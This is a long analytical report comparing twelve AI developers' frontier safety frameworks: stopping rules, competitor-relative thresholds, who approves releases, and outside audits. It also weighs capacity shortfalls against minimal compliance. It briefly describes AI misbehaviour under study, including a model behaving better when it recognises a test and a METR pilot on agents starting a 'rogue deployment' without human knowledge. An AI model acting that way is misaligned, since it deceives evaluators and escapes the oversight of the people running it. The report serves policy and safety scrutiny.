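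Suppose a model could guide an attacker through the laboratory work for a weapon, but the attacker would still have to pass a supplier's checks to get dangerous materials. Meta could add a scenario about obtaining the materials, find that the model didn't help with that step, and possibly resume development. This is defensible, because a remaining barrier makes the catastrophe less likely. But Meta would be looking for the barrier after its model had crossed the original threshold, when it had the strongest reason to find one.

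The definition of "Critical" was also circular. A model counted as "Critical" only if it would enable a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. If Meta judged that its safeguards worked, the model was not "Critical", so the instruction to stop did not apply.

In April 2026 Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations". Development may now proceed "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", which Meta elsewhere equates with its "moderate or lower" level. The threshold for "Critical" is also lower, because a model now qualifies if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The new rule therefore covers more models but is less explicit about stopping. If Meta applied it strictly, it would still halt development of any model it couldn't make safe. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists Meta, along with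 the three safety-adjacent developers, among the companies that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

### Measuring risk against competitors

Some frameworks make a company's duties depend partly on what its rivals do. All three safety-adjacent developers have a provision of this kind, and Meta's is the clearest example among the late adopters. The provisions take effect at different points:

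| Company | What the competitor's conduct can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025) | Whether a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, since it must "uniquely enable" a scenario | None stated |
| Anthropic (2025) | The safeguards that a threshold requires | Acknowledge the overall risk, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | The safeguards that a threshold requires | No increase in overall risk, public acknowledgement, and safeguards stronger than others' |
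| Google DeepMind (2025) | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable for deployment | No method stated |

Anthropic explained that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Its 2026 policy still lets the company justify a decision partly by comparing its models and safeguards with competitors'. Google DeepMind had no comparable provision until September 2025. Meta has kept the phrase "uniquely enable" for one of the two ways a model can now become "Critical".

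The argument for these clauses is that a fixed rule may only move customers to a rival with weaker safeguards. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models. One blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons, and the other blocks 60%. An attacker with access to both will use the weaker one. If the careful developer withdrew its model, the attacker would lose almost nothing, but ordinary customers would move to the careless developer and help fund its next, more capable model. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that static thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

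This argument is strongest when the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. It gives little support to a company that is ahead of everyone else, because its model would add a new danger. A company also can't inspect a competitor's safeguards closely, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that they are poor.

The main objection is that standards can fall together. Suppose one company blocks 90% of dangerous requests, and a second, which promises only to stay slightly safer, blocks 92%. If the first drops to 70%, the second can drop to 72% and still keep its promise. A third company that compares itself with the second can then follow. OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards remain stronger than others' would keep it from having the weakest safeguards, but would not by itself prevent this decline. Its requirement that overall risk not increase protects better against the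 decline, if OpenAI reads it literally.

A "uniquely enable" rule could fail even without a careless rival. If two companies used it and built models with the same dangerous ability in the same month, each could say its model was not unique. Both could then release their models, although the rule would have stopped either from releasing alone.

Small contributions can also add up. If ten developers each add an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe and each call that marginal, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

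1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or nearly 10%. Looking only at each developer's own addition would miss this total.

The clauses also differ in how easily outsiders could tell that a company had used them. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge a change, and Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to acknowledge the overall level of risk. Meta's rule involves no announcement, because a model that isn't unique never reaches that threshold. Google DeepMind says it balances safety with innovation but doesn't explain how it weighs a rival's conduct. OpenAI's clause is therefore the most specific of the four, and probably the least harmful.

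A threshold that applied to every developer would avoid both lost business and falling standards. The Seoul commitments left each company to set its own thresholds, so the companies would need some way to coordinate on a shared one.

### What no framework had when scored

Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% for setting a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as "jailbreak success rate must be <1%". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. They gave xAI 0% on this measure, despite its limit on answers to restricted questions, and only 10% for numerical indicators of risk. Meta published its illustrative refusal rates for biology later, in 2026.

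Nor did any company show that its safeguards would keep risk below a tolerance it had stated. Such an argument might run as follows. A company expects 1,000 people a year to try to use its model for an attack. Its safeguards fail against 1% of them, and 1 in 200 of those who get through goes on to succeed. The expected number of successful attacks each year is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.05,

or one every twenty years. If the company tolerated only one every hundred years, its safeguards could fail against no more than 0.2% of attackers. The company would then have a numerical target and a reason for it, and critics could dispute each of the inputs.

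These numbers are all invented, and a company would struggle to estimate the real ones because nobody knows how many people would try, and attackers who fail once can try again. But the companies did not state a numerical probability of harm they would accept, so even perfect data about attackers would not have shown whether their safeguards were good enough.

Safeguards against loss of control were the least developed, with a median score of 6%. The safety-adjacent developers averaged 22% and the late adopters 4%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for listing what its safeguards should ensure, but it gave no way to measure these aims. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" that its models were safe but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches". Meta left loss of control out of its 2025 framework. It now plans to expand its detection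 of threatening behaviour and to prepare safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) before its models reach the level at which it would test them more rigorously.

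## Who decides whether a model goes ahead

A stopping rule needs someone to apply it. If testers report a week before launch that a model could help novices make a pathogen, and its safeguards are unfinished, someone has to delay the launch or accept the risk. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but the companies assign this decision to very different people, and a few don't say who makes it.

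A framework can assign four roles. Assessors test the model and judge the results, advisers recommend what to do, a decider approves or refuses the release, and an overruler can reverse that decision. The table shows who holds each role according to the framework wording quoted by METR and by Stelling and colleagues, all of it from 2025 or earlier. A dash means the quoted wording gives the role to nobody.

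| Company | Assesses | Advises | Decides | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | Internal teams, and sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | – |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, using staff reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board of directors |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | – |
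| Magic | Engineering team | – | – | – |
| Naver | Future AI Center | Risk management working group | Board or risk management committee | – |
| Meta | Research or product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines, "as needed" | "A leadership team" | – |
| G42 | – | Frontier AI Governance Board | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | Chief Scientist | – |
| Microsoft | – | Unnamed authors of a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | – |
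| Amazon | Evaluation team | – | Senior leadership | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA | – | – | – | Risk management teams can "intervene" |

Two of the three safety-adjacent developers say who decides whether a model goes ahead, as do five of the nine late adopters. Only OpenAI expressly lets one body reverse another's decision. NVIDIA comes closest among the late adopters by giving its risk management teams authority to intervene in launch decisions, but it doesn't say whether they can stop a launch or only object to it. xAI says it designates "risk owners" but doesn't say who they are or what they may decide.

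### How the governance scores divide

Safety-adjacent developers average 32% on governance, compared with 19% for late adopters. That lead comes largely from Anthropic's 49%, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind average only 23.5%. Google DeepMind scores 12%, well below the median of 20%, partly because it had replaced three named councils with the unnamed function in the table. G42 scores 38%, slightly higher than OpenAI.

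The gap nearly disappears when the best provisions in each group are set side by side:

| What Stelling and colleagues looked for | Best safety-adjacent score | Best late-adopter score |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people who own each risk | Anthropic, 50% | Microsoft, 75% |
| A management committee for AI risk | All three, 0% | G42, 90% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Anthropic and OpenAI, 75% | Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft, 75% |
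| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft, 25% |
| A board committee that oversees AI risk | OpenAI, 90% | Naver, 90% |
| Oversight from outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | All nine, 0% |
| A public description of the arrangements | OpenAI, 75% | Microsoft, 90% |

The late adopters lead in three rows, trail in two and tie in two. Their high scores are spread across several companies, however, and no single company comes close to scoring high in every row. Ties to safety researchers seem to matter less here than they did for safeguards against misuse. This is plausible because banks and airlines have had risk committees for decades, and a company can copy that structure without knowing how to test a model.

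### The fullest arrangements

OpenAI describes its process in the most detail. Before a release, staff compile the results of automated tests into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it asks for deeper research. It also reviews a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. It can then recommend release, request more evaluation, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.

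All these recommendations go to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the decision-maker, and the board "may reverse a decision". The advisory group does have the final say on whether an ambiguous model falls under the framework.

OpenAI doesn't specify in the framework which team must run the tests. This became relevant in August 2026. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either account would be compatible with the framework if someone still wrote the reports and the advisory group still reviewed them.

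Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. Internal teams commented on each report, and the reports went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board. Anthropic also had to send the Trust the deployment decision and the feedback on it before going ahead. The Trust would therefore have learned of a bad decision in time to object, but the quoted provisions gave it no veto.

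G42's Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. None of these four titles belongs to someone who builds or sells models, which is unusual among the twelve companies. The board reviews risk assessments, checks G42's most capable models for compliance and investigates reported breaches, passing serious ones to the Executive Leadership Committee. Stelling and colleagues credit G42 with clear rules for go/no-go decisions, but the provisions METR quotes give the board "oversight" without saying whether it or the committee approves a release. (SaferAI's help in writing the framework may explain some of this structure.)

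Naver's Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss risks, a working group chooses which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. The directors are further from the daily pressure to launch than a product manager is. But the working group has a good deal of power, because the board might never discuss a model whose risks the group considered too minor to raise.

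Microsoft identifies its decision-makers by their responsibilities, as the executives who run its AI governance programme. They receive a written case that the model's risk is down to low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it in a trustworthy way. They must also judge whether the staff who made the recommendation tried in good faith to find the model's full capabilities. The executives may delegate the decision, but Microsoft doesn't say how senior a delegate must be.

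At Amazon, the evaluation team reports any result above a capability threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Before deciding whether to release the model, senior leaders approve the safeguards and review evidence that they work. The reporting line is clear, and it includes a security executive who doesn't run model development. But the team only has to report a model that crosses a threshold, so it doesn't have to report a near miss. Amazon also doesn't say which senior leader settles a disagreement.

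### Clear authority without independence

Cohere says who decides as clearly as any of the twelve companies. Its chief executive delegates to the Chief Scientist "final authority" over whether a product is safe and ready. Yet Cohere has the lowest governance score, 7%, and scores only 10% for its go/no-go rules. A customer would know who was responsible for a bad release, but not what evidence should have prevented it or who could have objected.

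Naming the person who decides whether to release a model stops executives from each claiming afterwards that someone else approved it, and it may make that person more careful. But it doesn't change that person's incentives. A chief executive who releases a model gains customers, revenue and perhaps a lead over a rival, while strangers may bear most of the harm if the model is dangerous.

OpenAI's framework is the clearest example. OpenAI states that its leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Under these rules, a member who repeatedly recommended delay could lose the seat within a year.

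OpenAI has some good reasons for this arrangement. If a release needed the group's approval, the group could block it by never reaching a conclusion. Leadership may also need to withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for a meeting. But the second reason only justifies letting leadership halt a model alone. OpenAI could allow that and still require the group's agreement for a release, with a deadline so that the group couldn't stall.

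The board is the remaining check, and it is more independent of the chief executive than the advisory group is. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair of the safety committee and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left it. It also noted that OpenAI's new framework didn't identify the advisory group's members.

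The board's power is less useful if directors don't hear about a dispute. The framework gives their committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require leaders to tell it whenever they reject the group's advice. The public would learn even less, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but not the group's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of that recommendation, so they are better placed than the public to notice when leaders reject it.

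Anthropic's joint decision looks stronger, but the chief executive and the officer "make the ultimate determination", which could mean either that both must agree or that the chief executive prevails if they don't. Stelling and colleagues were also unsure whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose each of the two wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe 20% of the time. If both must agree and their errors are independent, the company releases a dangerous model in

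0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4% of such cases. If the officer always defers to the chief executive, the figure is 20%, the same as if the officer didn't exist. Caution has a price as well. If each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, a rule that both must agree blocks 1 − 0.9² = 19% of them. The second signature is worth that price only if the officer can refuse and judges the evidence separately.

Giving the decision to someone other than the head of the product doesn't guarantee independence. Naver's directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and G42's four officials presumably report to executives who care about sales. But an official whose job is managing risk has less to gain from a launch than the head of the product does, which gives G42's and Microsoft's arrangements an advantage that isn't apparent from their wording alone.

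Employees can act as a further check, since they may know that a decision-maker ignored a warning. Anthropic and G42 both scored 90% on protection for staff who speak up, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. Anthropic's 2025 policy directed complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board so that the officer wouldn't handle them. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework refers to a policy for raising concerns but doesn't promise to protect people from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined in practice by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

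### Authority in the 2026 texts

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of executives, and told the company to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. Outsiders can identify who has the final say at OpenAI, but not at Google DeepMind.

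The reviewers graded Google DeepMind's current text, which includes the April 2026 revision, and they still found the question unsettled. The company may well have a capable internal committee, but readers can't tell from the framework whether its members are independent of the people who want to launch the model.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, doesn't change who decides. It divides legal responsibility between an American company and an Irish one, and gives the Irish company's directors oversight of severe risks for EU purposes, but doesn't say whether those directors can block a release. Where the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for further development, but the framework doesn't say who approves it. On how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that contains the override.

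OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework would be the obvious place to remove that power, but the company's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), discusses monitoring, alignment and security without mentioning the advisory group or the board. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training practices as still in progress.

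Leaders with this much power can still use it cautiously. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and in August it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called great cost. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who made those decisions or whether the advisory group asked for them.

The same announcement contains a decision rule more specific than anything in the framework's appendix. If automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule identifies who acts, sets a deadline and makes pausing the default. However, it applies to incidents during training and testing, and the chief executive still decides whether to release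 a model.

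## What outside review the frameworks allow

Most of the people who can question a release work for the company or sit on its board. Outsiders depend on what the company shows them. Suppose a developer announces that its new model can't help a novice make a pathogen. It could ask a biologist to comment on how it tested that claim, give another laboratory the model to test, or hire people to try to get past its safeguards. It could also ask an auditor to check that staff ran every test the framework requires, or to judge whether those tests and the threshold they are based on are good enough.

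A developer can pass one of these five reviews and fail another. An auditor might confirm that staff ran every test on schedule, although the tests were too easy to reveal any danger. The reviews also give outsiders different amounts of power, assuming the framework sets no special rules:

| Kind of review | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who can publish the result |
|---|---|---|---|
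| Expert advice | The company | Plans or results that the company selects | Usually only the company |
| Testing of the model | The company before release, anyone with access afterwards | The model, sometimes with fewer refusals | Before release, whoever the contract allows |
| Testing of safeguards | The company for security, anyone for a public chatbot's refusals | Computer systems, filters or refusals | For hired testers, whoever the contract allows |
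| Audit of compliance | The company | Test logs, internal records and staff | Whoever the contract allows |
| Audit of adequacy | Anyone for the published text, the company for the evidence behind it | The text, or also unpublished evidence | Anyone who uses only public material |

A company could improve on these defaults by letting its independent directors pick the auditor or guaranteeing the auditor's right to publish. None of the twelve guaranteed that right, and Stelling and colleagues scored all of them at 0% on whether they promised that outside evaluators could write their reports independently and without suppression.

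Stelling and colleagues needed nobody's permission for their own audit of adequacy, because they read only published frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "auditing" for work based on deep access to unpublished information. According to the paper, most outside assessments lack such access, and when assessors do get it, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

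### What the companies promise

Eight companies received some credit for external audit or review:

| Company | Score | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance, and outside advice on assessments |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | 75% | Outside review of compliance about once a year, limited to procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
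| Cohere | 25% | Independent penetration tests, and red-teaming with outsiders |
| Microsoft | 10% | A remark on the value of learning from outside review |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Possible involvement of outside experts |
| Meta | 10% | Possible involvement of outside experts |
| xAI | 10% | Possible access to unredacted publications for vetted outsiders |

The safety-adjacent developers average 45%, but a late adopter scores highest and Google DeepMind ties with three other developers for the lowest score. Stelling and colleagues mention no provision from Amazon, Magic, Naver or NVIDIA under this criterion.

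G42 and Anthropic both promised audits of compliance. Anthropic limited its reviewers to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could have reported that a round of tests finished three days late (Anthropic's own staff once reported such a delay), but not that the tests were poor. G42's clause also refers only to compliance, but it does not explicitly exclude substantive outcomes.

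The usefulness of this kind of audit depends on how specific the framework's clauses are. An auditor can check whether G42 circulated its test results internally every six months, but has no comparable way to check whether Google DeepMind "sought" to equip a model with "appropriate" tools. A company with a vague framework could therefore promise a strict annual audit and pass it every year.

OpenAI promises outside checks on its protections, but not on whether it follows its framework. It requires independent security audits for "High" models. Outsiders will test its safeguards against misuse if OpenAI considers this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". Cohere hires penetration testers to try to break into its systems. They might discover that a thief could reach a model's weights, but they wouldn't learn what the model can do.

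Microsoft's score is surprisingly low for a company that leads the twelve on internal audit, with 50%. It subjects its framework to independent internal auditors, but they are Microsoft employees. xAI is the only company to say what level of access outside reviewers would get, but it writes that it "may" grant that access. It dropped a firmer commitment to external red-teaming in August 2025.

Companies make weaker promises about letting outsiders test their models than about audits. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting others repeat their capability tests, and both can choose whether to allow it. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its testing methods. G42 loses its lead here too, because it seeks outside advice on its assessments only when it considers this appropriate.

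### An annual audit nobody has assessed

G42 published its framework in February 2025, so its first annual audit should have been due around February 2026. It is unclear whether that audit took place. The 90% score is based on G42's promise to hold annual audits. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade G42.

The quoted clause doesn't commit G42 to naming its auditor or publishing the findings, so G42 could have kept or broken its promise without outsiders knowing. A single page each year with the auditor's name, the dates and a list of breaches would be enough to show whether it kept the promise.

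Other companies have done more than they promised. According to METR's *Updates*, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. The Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI's external testing as strong but urged Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange audits of their frameworks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic also allowed an outside review that went well beyond procedure. In March 2026, METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR five passages cut from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It worried, for instance, that the model might behave better when it recognised a test.

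METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, shows what a reviewer can find with this kind of access. It examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.

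Anthropic followed up with five employees who had initially given a different answer, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. It relied instead on its own tests, and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. An auditor confined to procedure would probably have confirmed that Anthropic ran its survey and published its report. (Neither review could have delayed Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.)

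Anthropic could veto publication of the May review. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. Anthropic removed nothing from the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to the same kind of veto in October. Its reviewers saw only the internal version of the August Risk Report, and Anthropic again made no redactions. Reviewers who know about a veto may still write more cautiously.

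That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR published two results in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

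Under the new terms, Anthropic could remove unpublished information, and METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on that information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

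Readers therefore got a better-informed verdict in November than in May, but could check less of the reasoning behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on opaque judgment because a field can't develop safety standards from evidence it hasn't seen. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

Anthropic also chose its reviewer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of a Risk Report, but the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report. If it had, the Trust rather than management would have made the decision to seek a review.

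### The four-company pilot

Google and Meta had promised almost nothing about outside review, yet both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that METR ran early in 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text those models write while reasoning. Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast the company was progressing.

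METR's pilot examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust. The pilot assessed this risk and didn't audit any company's safety framework.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication. However, any company could leave the pilot without public disclosure until it had approved the use of its unpublished information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company began the pilot and dropped out.

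If companies can withdraw from an outside review without public notice, the published results can be misleading. Suppose ten companies enter a review and three have serious problems. If two of those three withdraw, the published report covers eight companies, one of which has a serious problem. The rate in the report is 12.5%, although the rate among the original ten was 30%.

METR acknowledged other compromises, made partly to protect its working relationships. It contested relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

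METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses free access to their models. It needs the companies' continued cooperation, which they can withdraw without breaking any promise in their frameworks. A commitment to annual outside review would help a little, because a company that disliked its reviewer could hire another but couldn't stop outside review altogether.

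### Security and the supply of reviewers

Many frameworks may say little about wide access partly because of a practical objection: every additional person with access might leak something. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for running public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

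Reviewers can reduce the risk of leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, which they refer to by codename (METR, 2026). Companies worry about information reaching rivals as well as thieves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

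Security is a good reason to keep weights and weapons-related results from most reviewers, but not to leave compliance audits out of a framework, because an auditor can use logs and dates to check whether a test took place. Security also doesn't require giving the company a veto over the review. A framework could state the November terms between METR and Anthropic in two sentences, one allowing the company to remove secrets and the other allowing the reviewer to disclose that it had done so.

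Such a clause could still be abused. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Reuters' sources also said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". If either company had written its position into its framework, outsiders could have held it to the wording during the negotiations.

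The other objection is that there aren't enough qualified reviewers. If each of the twelve companies wanted four reviewers working full time, they would need 48, and METR lists only 27 technical staff. A rule against working at two developers at once would make the shortage worse. Politics may shrink the pool further. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Money is probably a smaller obstacle, at least for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

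Even a large supply of reviewers might not be enough to audit adequacy. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This plausibly explains why none of the frameworks promises such an audit. A shortage of reviewers could also explain caution at Naver or Magic, since specialists may prefer to spend their time on the most capable models.

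A shortage of qualified reviewers doesn't explain why a framework would omit outside review of compliance. Checking records against a written rule requires auditing skills more than knowledge of biology, and Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. A company that doubts it can find reviewers can also make its promise conditional, as OpenAI did for tests of its safeguards. Neither the need for expertise nor the difficulty of finding reviewers is a strong objection for Microsoft. Its framework is already open to internal auditors, and a company of its size could hire an outside firm to check the same records.

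## Capacity shortfall and minimal compliance as rival explanations

Two companies can leave the same commitment out of their frameworks for different reasons. Suppose neither promises an annual outside audit. One has six people working on safety, and none of them has ever worked with an auditor. The other has a large audit department, but its executives cut the promise from a draft because the Seoul pledge didn't require it. Their published frameworks would be identical on this point.

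The small company left out the provision because of a capacity shortfall, meaning it lacked the staff, knowledge or methods to write the provision or carry it out. The large company could have supplied the provision but chose minimal compliance, promising no more than it needed to count as compliant. Advice and templates might fix the small company's framework but wouldn't improve the large one's, which probably won't change without pressure from governments, customers or the press.

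The labels "capacity shortfall" and "minimal compliance" apply to single provisions, so one company can receive both. They also overlap, because capacity is partly a choice. A rich company with three safety researchers may be unable to design a good test only because it didn't hire more. The signatories had about nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the pledge included a promise to devote enough resources to carrying it out. A wealthy signatory that blames a lack of staff is therefore admitting that it broke that promise. It has a better excuse if nobody had developed the method it needed.

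### Why governments fall short of treaties

Scholars of international law have argued over a similar question for decades. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break treaties deliberately, and attributes violations to ambiguous wording, limited capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take.

Some commitments take much more capacity to keep than others. Even the poorest state can keep a promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, a state has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes scientific judgment, officials and money. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of commitment. A developer needs specialists to run a trial with a hundred novices, but almost none to wait for a named executive's signature before a release.

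Chayes and Chayes' best example of limited capacity is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the member states had fully reported their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals it restricts. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't comply without technical help.

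Chayes and Chayes also defend general wording because drafters can't foresee every case, parties may agree on a direction before they agree on details, and precise rules create loopholes. But they treat ambiguity and incapacity as defences that excuse a party only if it acted in good faith. They accept that some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of carrying them out. They think such cases are rare, though they admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general.

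In the main reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that compliance looks good because governments choose treaties that are easy to keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. By this measure the Montreal Protocol looks shallow, since other researchers had concluded that it largely codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

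Downs and colleagues illustrate the role of enforcement with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut them, but each gains more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. The only deterrent is that the other country will retaliate by raising its own tariffs. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain cuts of more than about 37%. Countries that expect weak enforcement therefore have reason to agree on small cuts.

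The two accounts of the Montreal Protocol are compatible. Poor countries may have lacked the means to report, while large producers promised little beyond what they had already planned. Both explanations could also apply to the Seoul signatories.

The Seoul pledge has no penalties, and each company writes its own thresholds, so the signatories were even freer than treaty negotiators to make easy promises. By this reasoning, all twelve frameworks should be shallow, including those of the safety-adjacent developers. Detailed frameworks can be shallow too. If Anthropic would have tested its models every six months anyway, writing this down made its framework more specific without changing what the company did. The theory of shallow promises therefore doesn't explain by itself why the late adopters wrote less. They may have been less willing to bind themselves, or had fewer existing practices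 to describe.

### Policies adopted for appearance

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations often adopt offices, programmes and policies because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. These are easy to find, since ready-made "building blocks" are "littered around the societal landscape". Taking all of them seriously would constantly conflict with daily work, so organisations keep them separate from it, a practice sociologists call decoupling.

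Meyer and Rowan's signs of decoupling include "ambiguous or vacuous" goals and inspections that have become a ceremony. Organisations also describe what they do instead of what they achieve, as when a hospital counts how many patients it treated but not how many it cured. A framework that promises "regular evaluations" without saying what result would stop a release fits this description fairly well.

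But decoupling doesn't require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan expect staff to work hard behind the scenes to make things function, so a developer could publish a framework for show and still test its models carefully.

Decoupling can also happen without a plan. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies that had adopted social responsibility policies. They matched companies in the same industry that had carried out their policies to different degrees, and drew on 359 interviews with executives and outsiders. Gaps between policy and practice were intentional where outsiders knew much less than managers about the company's practices, and these gaps depended on how managers saw their interests. When outsiders wanted conflicting things, gaps emerged unintentionally and depended on how far managers agreed about what was expected.

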